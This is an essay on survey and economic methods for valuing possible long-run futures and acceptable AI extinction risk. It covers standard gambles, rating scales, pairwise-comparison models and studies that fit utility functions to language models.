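Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, doesn't change which of them is better. Suppose a coin toss will lead to extinction if it lands heads, and to either A or B if it lands tails. The heads outcome is the same in both cases, so it should not affect whether A or B is better. One objection concerns fairness. Imagine two equally good futures, one in which only the descendants of northerners flourish and one in which only the descendants of southerners do. Tossing a coin between them may seem better than picking one, because everybody gets a chance. Independence implies that the coin toss is no better than either future.

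If all four conditions hold, there is a value function v that ranks prospects by their expected value. But v may not match how valuable a respondent thinks each future is. Suppose she believes that F contains a tenth as much happiness as the best feasible future and that happiness is all that matters. She still prefers F until the chance of the best future reaches 50%, because she is afraid of losing everything. The gamble therefore gives F a value of 0.5, but she may object that she values it at 0.1 and is just being careful.

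MacAskill and Moorhouse define v as the value of a prospect, so for them her caution is part of her valuation and 0.5 is correct. Someone who wants to keep caution separate from value has to give up independence. Refusing to be cautious also has a drawback. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, a gamble with a 1 in 5,000 chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is twice as good as guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this willingness to trade guaranteed large goods for small chances of enormous ones "fanaticism" and count it as a problem for views without a ceiling.

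### Hoping for a gamble and choosing it

Economists normally use these conditions to describe which prospects a person prefers, while MacAskill and Moorhouse use them to describe which prospects are better. A person can prefer a prospect that they think is worse. For example, a dying man may prefer a reckless gamble on advanced AI because nothing else could save him, even though he thinks it is worse for the world.

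MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a moral view can also meet all four conditions without always recommending the best outcome. A respondent could therefore hope, as a bystander with no influence over events, that the gamble happens, and still think it wrong for anyone to choose it. If F is worth 0.3 to her, a gamble with a 35% chance of the best future is better than F, but whoever chose the gamble would expose eight billion people to a 65% chance of death without their consent.

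Which of these judgements she reports depends on how the question is worded. If she is asked "Would you press the button?", she may think about consent, responsibility and guilt, and a high p might then reflect her respect for other people's rights instead of a high opinion of F. It would be better to tell her that chance will settle the matter and nobody can influence it, and then ask which prospect she would hope for.

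### How people handle the chances

Even a respondent who accepts all four conditions may not follow them when she answers. In a hypothetical choice published by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, 80% of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Under the independence condition, the preference should not have changed, because each new option is a 25% chance of the original option and a 75% chance of nothing. Kahneman and Tversky called this tendency to give extra weight to sure outcomes the certainty effect.

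A standard gamble nearly always has a certain prospect on one side, so the effect shifts answers in a predictable direction. Respondents will tend to demand a higher chance of the best future before they give up F, which makes F look more valuable than it would in a comparison of two gambles.

Tversky and Kahneman later fitted a curve to people's choices between gambles for money. On this curve, a typical person treats a 1% chance of a gain as if it were about 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42%, a 90% chance as 71% and a 99% chance as 91%. The table uses these figures to show how inaccurate a standard gamble could be if people weighted chances of utopia the same way and the two weights in each gamble added up to 1.

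| Chance of the best future in her answer | F by the formula | F after allowing for weighting | D by the formula | D after allowing for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.055 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.42 | −1 | −0.7 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.71 | −9 | −2.5 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 | −99 | −10 |

The errors are moderate for good futures, except near the bottom of the scale, and severe for dystopias, with a tenfold exaggeration in the last row. Correcting each answer with an average curve would be risky, because people differ a good deal and nobody knows whether the curve for money applies to human extinction.

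Very small and very large probabilities cause trouble even without probability weighting, because few people have any feeling for small differences between them. A respondent who values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 has to tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from a chance of 1 in 5,000, because the second answer would double her valuation. At the other end, moving q from 99.8% to 99.9% changes the value of a dystopia from −499 to −999.

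One remedy is to replace a single comparison involving a tiny probability with several involving larger ones. Let G be a civilisation that fills a modest part of the reachable universe. Suppose a respondent judges that a guaranteed utopia is as good as a 1% chance of G, and that a guaranteed G is as good as a 1% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise in both cases. Utopia is then worth 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the best feasible future, and the respondent never has to think about a chance below 1%. But the errors multiply. If each 1% could have been anything from 0.5% to 2%, the final value could be anything from 0.000025 to 0.0004, a sixteenfold range.

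The certainty effect is easier to deal with, because the interviewer can make both options risky. Suppose the respondent judges a 50% chance of F to be as good as a 15% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise in both cases. Then 0.5 × v(F) = 0.15, so v(F) = 0.3. Comparing two risks also suits the subject better, since no real policy offers a guaranteed future.

### Surveys of accepted risk

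Interviewers could ask the public about all of this, but no survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to have run a full standard gamble on human extinction, in which the interviewer changes the risk until each person finds the two prospects equally good. The closest is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which covered 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

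Taken at face value, that answer implies that the benefits are worth very little. Let s be the value of the world as it is and w its value with the benefits, and suppose the catastrophe is extinction, with a value of 0. Anyone who refuses on grounds of value alone thinks that s is greater than 0.99w, and therefore that solving climate change and adding 20 years to every life would improve the world by about 1% at most. If the catastrophe would spare most people, which the word "catastrophic" allows, anyone who refuses must value the benefits even less.

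More likely, many respondents weren't weighing values this way. In the same survey, 94% said that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, for which Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. People who judge AI by airline standards will reject a 1% risk before considering the benefits. Others may doubt that the benefits would arrive, or think that nobody has the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

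About 80% of respondents in the same survey would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. This is good evidence that people will accept a delay for safety. It doesn't show how much value they think they would give up by waiting, because the question, as Noetel describes it, doesn't specify any benefit that would be postponed.

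An informal online poll comes closer to a standard gamble. In Kruger's *should we build asi*, visitors vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The utopia offers cures for all diseases, lives as long as people want, and more wealth for each person than the richest person alive has now. A yes vote based on the value of the outcomes implies that the future without the superintelligence is worth less than 90% of that utopia, while a no vote implies that it is worth more or that the visitor objects to the gamble itself. Volunteers on a website don't represent the public, and a single vote gives only an upper or lower limit on each person's valuation. A proper survey could use the same scenario, show different risks to different random groups, and find the risk at which support falls below half.

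### Deriving the acceptable risk from a formula

Economists have also estimated such numbers without asking anyone about extinction. They assume a utility function, which gives the wellbeing a person gets from each level of consumption, and fit it to what people pay to avoid small risks to their own lives. They then calculate the largest risk of extinction that AI's benefits would justify.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has done the best-known work of this kind. A standard estimate of the value of an American life is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a year of life at six years of consumption. The result then depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When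 γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but when γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling.

The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that Jones's calculation would justify. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Halving mortality doubles the average lifespan to 200 years.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth a year | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
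|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and no level of consumption can make a year worth more than 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, a jump to infinite wealth would justify a risk of 1 in 7, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 units is worth the same as a certain 6. But ordinary growth would gradually close part of the gap, and on Jones's figures this halves the acceptable risk, which gives the 7.1%. Jones (2025) explains the intuition in a set of slides: nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and people who already live well need more years to enjoy it.

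Choosing γ is therefore much like answering a standard gamble in advance. If extinction is worth 0 and infinite consumption is worth 1, today's standard of living, continued for ever, is worth 6/7 (about 0.86) when γ is 2 and 12/13 (about 0.92) when γ is 3. When γ is 1, it is worth 0, because infinite consumption would be infinitely good and any chance of it would justify risking extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing, and most economists who study such questions use values above 1.

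In a simpler version of the model, where the danger builds up for as long as people use the AI, a small change in the risk has an equally large effect. With γ at 1 and a 1% risk of extinction a year, Jones finds it best to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings the total risk to one in three. If the annual risk is 2%, it is best not to start, because each year of use adds 10% growth, or five times the risk, while a year of life is already worth six times annual consumption.

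Longer lives change the results because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction and aren't subject to the ceiling on the value of consumption. Giving more weight to future people can then raise or lower the acceptable risk. For infinite consumption with γ at 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves, because all future generations would live longer too.

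Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar function and reach far more extreme numbers. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, and they discount future wellbeing at 3% a year. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 45% with γ at 1, but about 0.001% with γ at 2. Even if extinction were certain, a planner would accept AI as long as extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover with γ at 1, or at least 379 years after it with γ at 2.

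Their 0.001% is thousands of times smaller than any of Jones's figures for the same γ, mostly because of where their function sets zero wellbeing, rather than because of growth or discounting. The function treats life at bare subsistence as no better than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With γ at 2, today's wellbeing is then within 0.002% of its upper limit, so people have almost nothing left to gain. A year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion on Jones's figure for consumption, and nobody behaves as if it were. If today's consumption is instead set at seven times subsistence, which matches Jones's value of life, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of about 8%.

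Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by allowing the economy to grow without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI safer, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

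In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaces consumption with years of life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everybody, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as pushing for faster AI development and calls that push abhorrent.

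The 97% threshold assumes that a year in the distant future counts as much as next year. Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the threshold to about 44%. A smaller gain also lowers it. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, a case Bostrom considers, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The Australian survey offered the same 20 extra years, along with a solution to climate change, and half of the respondents refused the offer at a risk of 1%.

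The Australians also disagree with Bostrom about waiting, which four fifths of them preferred. On his figures for life expectancy, launching at once with a 5% risk gives people an average of 1,330 more years. Waiting ten years to cut the risk to 0.5% gives them about 1,090, because more than a fifth of them would die in the meantime. The Australians may not believe in lives of 1,400 years, and they may also care about people who haven't been born yet, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out of this paper.

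Jones acknowledges a related gap in his own model. His calculation treats a disaster certain to kill a tenth of the population as being as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, because each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. Many people feel that the extinction risk is worse. The first disaster would leave more than seven billion people to continue history, while the second carries a 10% chance of leaving nobody.

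## Ratings, ratio judgements and paired comparisons

A standard gamble measures a respondent's attitude to risk along with her values, and some people refuse to gamble with human extinction. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking questions that don't involve chance. They can ask her to mark each future on a labelled line, to say how many times as good one future is as another, or to pick the better of two. Most people find these questions easier than a gamble. But the four conditions behind the gamble no longer justify treating the answers as a cardinal scale, so researchers need another reason to think the numbers measure how far apart the futures are in value.

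### Placing futures on a line

On a rating line, extinction might be at 0 and common-sense utopia at 100, and the respondent marks where the peaceful AI civilisation belongs. Health economists often use a similar line, drawn as a thermometer, to value states of health. A mark at 30 means only that the respondent placed the outcome 30% of the way up the line, whereas a 30 from a gamble means she considers it as good as a 30% chance of the top outcome. The rating task doesn't require her to treat equal lengths as equal differences in value.

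A line also has limited room. Suppose the best feasible future is at 100, and a respondent puts common-sense utopia at 95 because it sounds wonderful. She then reads about a utopia that fills a galaxy and another that fills a million galaxies. She has to fit both into the last five points, even if she thinks each is a thousand times as good as the one before. Similarly, if the line stops at 0, she has to put every dystopia at the same point as extinction. Showing her the whole list before she marks anything helps only if the line has room for the full range of values she wants to assign.

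Ratings also depend on what else is in the list. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people compromise between two ways of using a scale. One is to place each item according to how far it lies from the worst item to the best. The other is to spread the items evenly along the scale, so that each one's rank determines its place. Suppose a respondent thinks the AI civilisation is 40% of the way from extinction to common-sense utopia, and gives the two ways equal weight. The table shows her rating when three futures worse than the AI civilisation are added to the list, and when three better ones are added instead.

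| Three other futures in the list | Place by value | Place by rank | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worse than the AI civilisation | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| All better than the AI civilisation | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Her opinion is the same in both rows, but one rating is twice the other. Ratings of the same future are therefore hard to compare between surveys that use different lists. A researcher can measure the effect by giving different lists to randomly assigned groups and including a few of the same futures in every list.

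### Naming a multiple

Unlike a rating scale, magnitude estimation has no maximum. Stevens used it to study sensations such as loudness. In one version, the experimenter plays a tone, calls it 10, and asks the listener to give other tones numbers in proportion, so that a tone that sounds twice as loud gets 20. This first tone is called the reference item, or modulus. In the other version, there is no reference item, and listeners choose their own starting number.

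Juries in American injury cases do something similar when they set punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish the defendant. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, gave personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service. The respondents largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were much more erratic. The awards were still erratic when the researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries of twelve.

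*Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, the legal version of the study by Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, connects the difference to the two scales. Respondents judged outrage and punishment on a scale from 0 to 6, and their answers were similar across race, age, education, wealth and gender. The dollar scale has no upper limit. *Outrage heuristic*, Sunstein's later look back at this research, describes the jurors' problem as "scaling without a modulus". Jurors know roughly how angry they are, but nobody has told them how many dollars match a given level of anger.

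One juror might award $50,000 in a first case and $200,000 in a second, while another awards $10 million and $40 million. The second juror's awards are 200 times larger, but both jurors think the second case deserves four times as much as the first. If the court had fixed the first award at $1 million, both would have awarded $4 million in the second case. A reference item like this removes differences in scale but leaves disagreement about how the cases compare, such as when one juror thinks the second case is four times as bad as the first and another thinks it is forty times as bad.

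People agree more on short bounded scales partly because the bounds limit how far apart their answers can be, since two answers between 0 and 6 can't differ by more than six points. Greater agreement is therefore not a good reason to use these scales in surveys about the future. The limit may not matter much for jurors, but it would stop respondents with the widest-ranging views about the future from expressing their full range. Fixing common-sense utopia at 100 and allowing higher answers gives respondents a modulus (a reference value) without a ceiling.

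### Turning choices into distances

Respondents can choose the better of two futures without giving any numbers. A single choice shows which future they prefer but not how much better they think it is, so researchers usually estimate that from how consistent the choices are. If people nearly always choose A over B but choose B over C only slightly more than half the time, researchers using the standard methods infer that A is far above B and that B is close to C.

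The commonest statistical model of this kind comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that Ernst Zermelo had anticipated it in 1929 with a method for rating chess players. Each item i has a score θᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

The distance θᵢ − θⱼ is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing i over j. Suppose a survey finds the first two shares in this table.

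| Comparison | Share choosing the first | Odds | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia over AI civilisation | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| AI civilisation over extinction | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| Common-sense utopia over extinction (predicted) | 96.4% | 27 to 1 | 3.3 |

With extinction at 0 and common-sense utopia at 100, the AI civilisation is at 67. The researcher can check the model by also asking the question in the last row and seeing whether about 96% choose the utopia.

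Louis Thurstone's model, from the 1920s, tells a similar story in terms of impressions. Each time a respondent considers a future, she forms an impression of its value that varies around an average μ with standard deviation σ, and she chooses whichever future makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions are independent and follow bell curves,

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

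where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With the same shares as before and equal σ for every future, the AI civilisation is at 66 instead of 67, so the choice between the two models hardly matters here.

Both models assume that people confuse two futures more often when their values are closer, and the estimated distances depend almost entirely on this assumption. Suppose two common-sense utopias are identical except that one has an extra happy person. If 99 out of 100 respondents choose the larger one, the Bradley–Terry distance is 4.6, four times the distance between common-sense utopia and the AI civilisation. Nobody would say that one person matters that much. Respondents would agree because the two descriptions are otherwise the same, which makes the comparison very easy.

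A respondent who never contradicts herself gives the researcher no distances. If everyone prefers utopia to extinction, the odds are infinite and so is the distance. If the share who prefer utopia rises from 99% to 99.9%, the distance increases from 4.6 to 6.9, and a few careless answers could produce or hide a change of that size. This is awkward for a scale with extinction and utopia as its endpoints, since most people will find that comparison easy.

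Researchers seldom ask one person the same question twenty times, because she would remember her answer. They usually pool many people's choices instead, so a split of 75 to 25 has two possible explanations. Everyone may find the utopia slightly better but sometimes choose the AIs by mistake, or three quarters may find the utopia enormously better while one quarter sincerely prefers the AIs. The formula gives the same distance in both cases, but in the second case that distance measures how common a view is rather than how strongly anyone holds it.

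### Sempere's utility function extractor

A researcher can also ask people directly how far apart items are in value, instead of inferring the distances from their mistakes. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* describes a small web application that Nuño Sempere built for this purpose at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on estimation. The application shows the user two items and asks how many times as valuable one is as the other. A user might answer that a founding paper in a field is worth 50 times as much as a popular book, meaning that she would be indifferent between the paper and 50 books as valuable as that one.

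The application uses merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, to decide which pairs to show. Merge sort divides the list into small groups, puts each group in order, and merges the groups by comparing their items. Fifteen items form 105 pairs, but merge sort needs at most 45 comparisons. It also rules out a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

The ratios can still conflict. In one of Sempere's examples, a user values item B at about 50 times item A, and item C at 100 times item B, which implies that C is worth about 5,000 times as much as A. But when asked to compare A and C directly, the user says about 1,000. Sempere wanted such conflicts to be visible. Comparing every item with one standard item would hide them, and a different standard item might produce different values.

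To get a single number for each item, the application gives one reference item the value 1 and finds the chains of comparisons that link every other item to it. It uses only chains that always go up or always go down in value. Suppose three chains put an item at 60, 20 and 25 times the value of the reference item. The application takes the geometric mean, the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, which is about 31. A geometric mean suits ratios because answers of "ten times as good" and "a tenth as good" average to "equally good", whereas the ordinary mean of 10 and 0.1 is about 5.

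### Six researchers and fifteen works

Sempere then tried the application on six researchers whose judgement he respected, including Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author on the essays about better futures. They valued pieces of research rather than futures. The 15 works ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Shannon's founding text of information theory, and the reference item was a paper on how targets go wrong when people optimise for them. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task.

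In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere reports that the six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable some were than others. Moorhouse put the most valuable work 5.1 orders of magnitude above the least valuable, a factor of about 126,000. Gavin Leech's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

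Some of them also contradicted themselves. One chain of Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one work was worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33 times. Leech had tried to keep his answers consistent, and Sempere found that he mostly succeeded. Yet one pair of works differed in value by a factor of 10 according to one chain of his answers and 50,000 according to another.

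Sempere had hoped to use the group's estimates as a common unit for judging research, but gave that up for the time being. He suspected that people who fund research have equally inconsistent views. The group's six members are used to working with numbers and know the subject well, so a general audience would probably be less consistent.

The task itself may have inflated the disagreement. Some participants weren't sure whether "value" meant everything that followed from a work or only what would not have happened without it. For Shannon's text, the difference depends on how soon someone else would have invented information theory. Participants also had to guess facts, such as how many people read each work and what they did as a result. A wide range can be plausible, though. If a book has 100,000 times as many readers as an encyclopedia stub, concerns an issue 1,000 times as important and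 contains 1,000 times as many new ideas, multiplying these factors gives a difference of 11 orders of magnitude.

A survey about futures could remove much of the factual guesswork by describing what happens in each one. But on a linear view, futures also differ in value by many orders of magnitude, which is probably what caused the most trouble in the experiment. People have no everyday experience of how a factor of a thousand differs from a factor of a million. Respondents would also get no feedback, since nobody finds out afterwards how good a future was. It is therefore reasonable to expect fairly stable rankings and unstable ratios again, although the experiment can't show how large the errors would be.

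### Treating contradictions as measurement error

The statistician Jonas Moss thought the results were better than they looked. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, treats each ratio as a true ratio multiplied by an error. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(stated ratio of i to j) = βᵢ − βⱼ + error.

Here βᵢ is the logarithm of the value of item i, with β set to 0 for the reference item. This is an ordinary linear regression, which any statistics program can fit. It works whenever the comparisons link all the items together, so the researcher doesn't need merge sort and has no reason to avoid cycles.

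The regression also gives long chains of answers less weight than Sempere's geometric mean does. Suppose a respondent says that common-sense utopia is twice as valuable as the AI civilisation, that the best feasible future is 100 times as valuable as common-sense utopia, and that the best feasible future is 50 times as valuable as the AI civilisation. The first two answers together imply a ratio of 200 between the best feasible future and the AI civilisation, but the direct answer is 50. Sempere's geometric mean of the two is 100. The regression gives about 79 because it weights the direct answer twice as heavily as the chain, which combines two uncertain answers.

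The typical size of a person's errors measures their inconsistency. For five of the six researchers it was between 0.86 and 1.04 in natural logarithms, so a typical answer was off by a factor of two to three. Leech scored 2.22, a factor of about nine. His score fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four of his answers, which suggests that a few outliers caused the high score. Moss recommends regression methods that give less weight to such outliers.

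Moss also measured how well the six agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and was impressed by the overall result of 0.70. Pairs scored from 0.40, for Moorhouse and Leech, to 0.91, for Leech and Yagudin. This is compatible with Sempere's gloomier account because Moss compared logarithms. If one person values a work at a thousand and another at a million, they are only three units apart on a logarithmic scale that spans 12, but a grant-maker would act very differently depending on whose number they used. An expected value adds up the values themselves, so good agreement between logarithms may not be enough for a decision.

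Uncertainty about single items was very large. For Leech, the 95% interval for Shannon's text ran from 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference item. Fitting one model to all six researchers narrowed it to between 44 and 10,740.

Sempere and Moss disagree about what respondents should do when their answers contradict each other. Sempere suggests that they revise their answers to make them more consistent before discussing them with other respondents. Moss advises against trying to be consistent, because someone who calculates each answer from her earlier ones adds no new information and carries any early mistake into the later ones. Moss's advice is right if she has a stable opinion that each answer measures with some error. But many people have never thought about how an AI civilisation compares with a utopia, so they may not have a stable opinion until they have worked through the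 contradictions. Researchers could collect quick, independent answers first, keep them, and show respondents the contradictions afterwards.

### Ratios with uncertainty, and the trouble with zero

Sempere later changed the application so that respondents could also answer with a range, such as "1 to 10 times". *Relative value functions*, from the same institute, proposes storing the ratios themselves, each with its uncertainty, instead of giving every item a value in a common unit.

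In its example, an extra dollar is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and five dollars are worth between 0.005 and 500. These ranges overlap almost completely, so someone who treated them as independent would conclude that there is about a one-in-three chance that one dollar is worth more than five. Nobody believes this, because whatever makes the first value low also makes the second low. People are sure of the ratio between the two values, and a direct estimate that five dollars are worth 4.8 to 5 times as much as one dollar preserves that information.

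Judgements about futures have the same structure. A respondent may have no idea whether AIs are conscious, and so put the AI civilisation anywhere from 0 to 70. She may still be confident that a civilisation with twice as many such AIs would be about twice as good, if it is worth anything. People who disagree about the worth of AIs could also agree on that ratio. To save labour, the proposal would use a short computer program to generate the full table of ratios from a few basic estimates. Moss doubts that it is worth asking respondents for ranges, since the conflicts between their simple answers already show how uncertain they are.

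Simple ratios have a worse problem when values can be zero or negative. If extinction is set at 0, the ratio of a utopia's value to extinction's is undefined. A ratio also doesn't show whether both values are positive or both are negative. A respondent who values the AI civilisation at 30 and its double at 60 gives a ratio of 2, and so does one who thinks the AIs suffer and answers −30 and −60. *Relative value functions* therefore recommends storing the two values together where signs may differ, as 30:60 or −30:−60.

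A questionnaire can avoid both problems by asking about distances from extinction. The respondent first says whether each future is better or worse than extinction, much as the health economists sort states of health into better and worse than death. She then says how many times as far from extinction one future is as another. The questionnaire scores futures she considers exactly as good as extinction at 0 and leaves them out of the ratio questions.

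### Fitting utilities to language models

The largest recent effort to turn choices between outcomes into cardinal values used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as respondents. Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They showed the outcomes in pairs to 23 models, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and accepted only A or B as an answer. Most outcomes were single events, not whole futures.

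The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. When a model had no clear preference, the order affected which outcome it chose. GPT-4o tended to answer A regardless of which outcome was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging over both orders turned these cases into a 50–50 split and improved the fit to the models' other choices. Comparing every pair would have taken too many questions, so a program repeatedly selected pairs of outcomes that had close estimated values or that it had rarely used.

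Mazeika and colleagues then fitted Thurstone's model to the choices, giving each outcome an average utility μ and its own spread σ. In larger language models, the fitted utilities were better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. The probability that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. The researchers concluded that language models have coherent value systems that grow stronger with scale.

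Neither result provides much information about the distances between utilities. The researchers measured accuracy by counting how often the outcome with the higher utility was also the one the model usually chose, so any stretching of the scale that kept the order would have given the same score. Their test with lotteries is more relevant. They compared a model's fitted utility for a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. A standard gamble assumes that the two are equal, and the researchers found that the gap between them shrank in more capable models.

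The most widely discussed results were exchange rates. For each kind of good, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity, and calculated what quantities of two goods have equal utility. On this calculation GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The method magnifies small errors. If two goods have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the difference between their b values divided by a. With a at 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of 10, and an error of only 0.35 in that difference would double or halve it.

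Mazeika and colleagues checked the fits by translating the questions into other languages, rewording them, relabelling the options and surrounding the questions with software logs. The utilities changed little. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and fitted separate utilities for each setting.

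The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The price of a human life in money nearly doubled between two of the settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the setting was a school essay, but for none of them when the question had no setting. The question without a setting, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, produced some of the most unusual rankings.

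Some of the instability in the exchange rates may come from the choice of zero. Paired choices fix utilities only up to a constant, so Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of 0 in every setting and calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. When the divisor is close to 0, a tiny shift in it changes the rate greatly. For one pair in twenty, the highest rate was on average at least 38 times the lowest. But the changes in rank don't depend on the zero, and they are enough to show that the values aren't fixed properties of a model.

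Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a single scale exists. If one set of scores plus identically distributed noise explains the choices, and A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. They tested this rule on seven language models with jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, and rejected it in nearly every case. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

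*Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own spread, so its version of Thurstone's model can depart from the 60–70 rule, but it can't produce that cycle. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles were rare only in the largest models they tested, and Chawla and colleagues used smaller ones. Chawla and colleagues' alternative is a mixture of several Bradley–Terry scales, with each answer drawn from one of them. It often predicted new choices better than a single scale, though for some models one scale was enough. For the human answers to the moral dilemmas, the fitted mixture was equivalent to about 2.6 equally common scales. Researchers who pool people's choices between futures could likewise test whether one scale is enough before reporting a single set of distances.

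Utilities that predict choices well may not predict anything else. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstone utilities to language models and kept only fits that predicted at least 85% of held-out choices. It then gave the models competitive tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking, so a model that acted on its utilities should have produced better entries for the outcomes it ranked highly. The paper reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. Researchers who survey people about whole futures can't run this check, because they can't offer a future as a prize.

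## What AI researchers and safety specialists have answered

The large surveys of AI researchers have used none of these methods. The question closest to measuring value divides the long-run effects of advanced AI into five categories, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Respondents estimate how probable each category is, but not how good or bad it would be. AI safety specialists have also mostly answered questions about probability, often about events that can't be identified without a value judgement.

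### Five categories from good to bad

In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, as Müller and Bostrom recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). About half of those who answered his question on the risk of a machine "takeover" called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. A "substantial risk" can mean a fair chance of something moderately bad or a small chance of something terrible, so these answers mix how likely respondents thought a takeover was with how bad they thought it would be.

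Müller and Bostrom partly separated the two in their survey in 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to assume that machines would some day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then asked how positive or negative the overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Of about 550 people invited, 170 replied. Respondents divided 100% among five answers, giving on average 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

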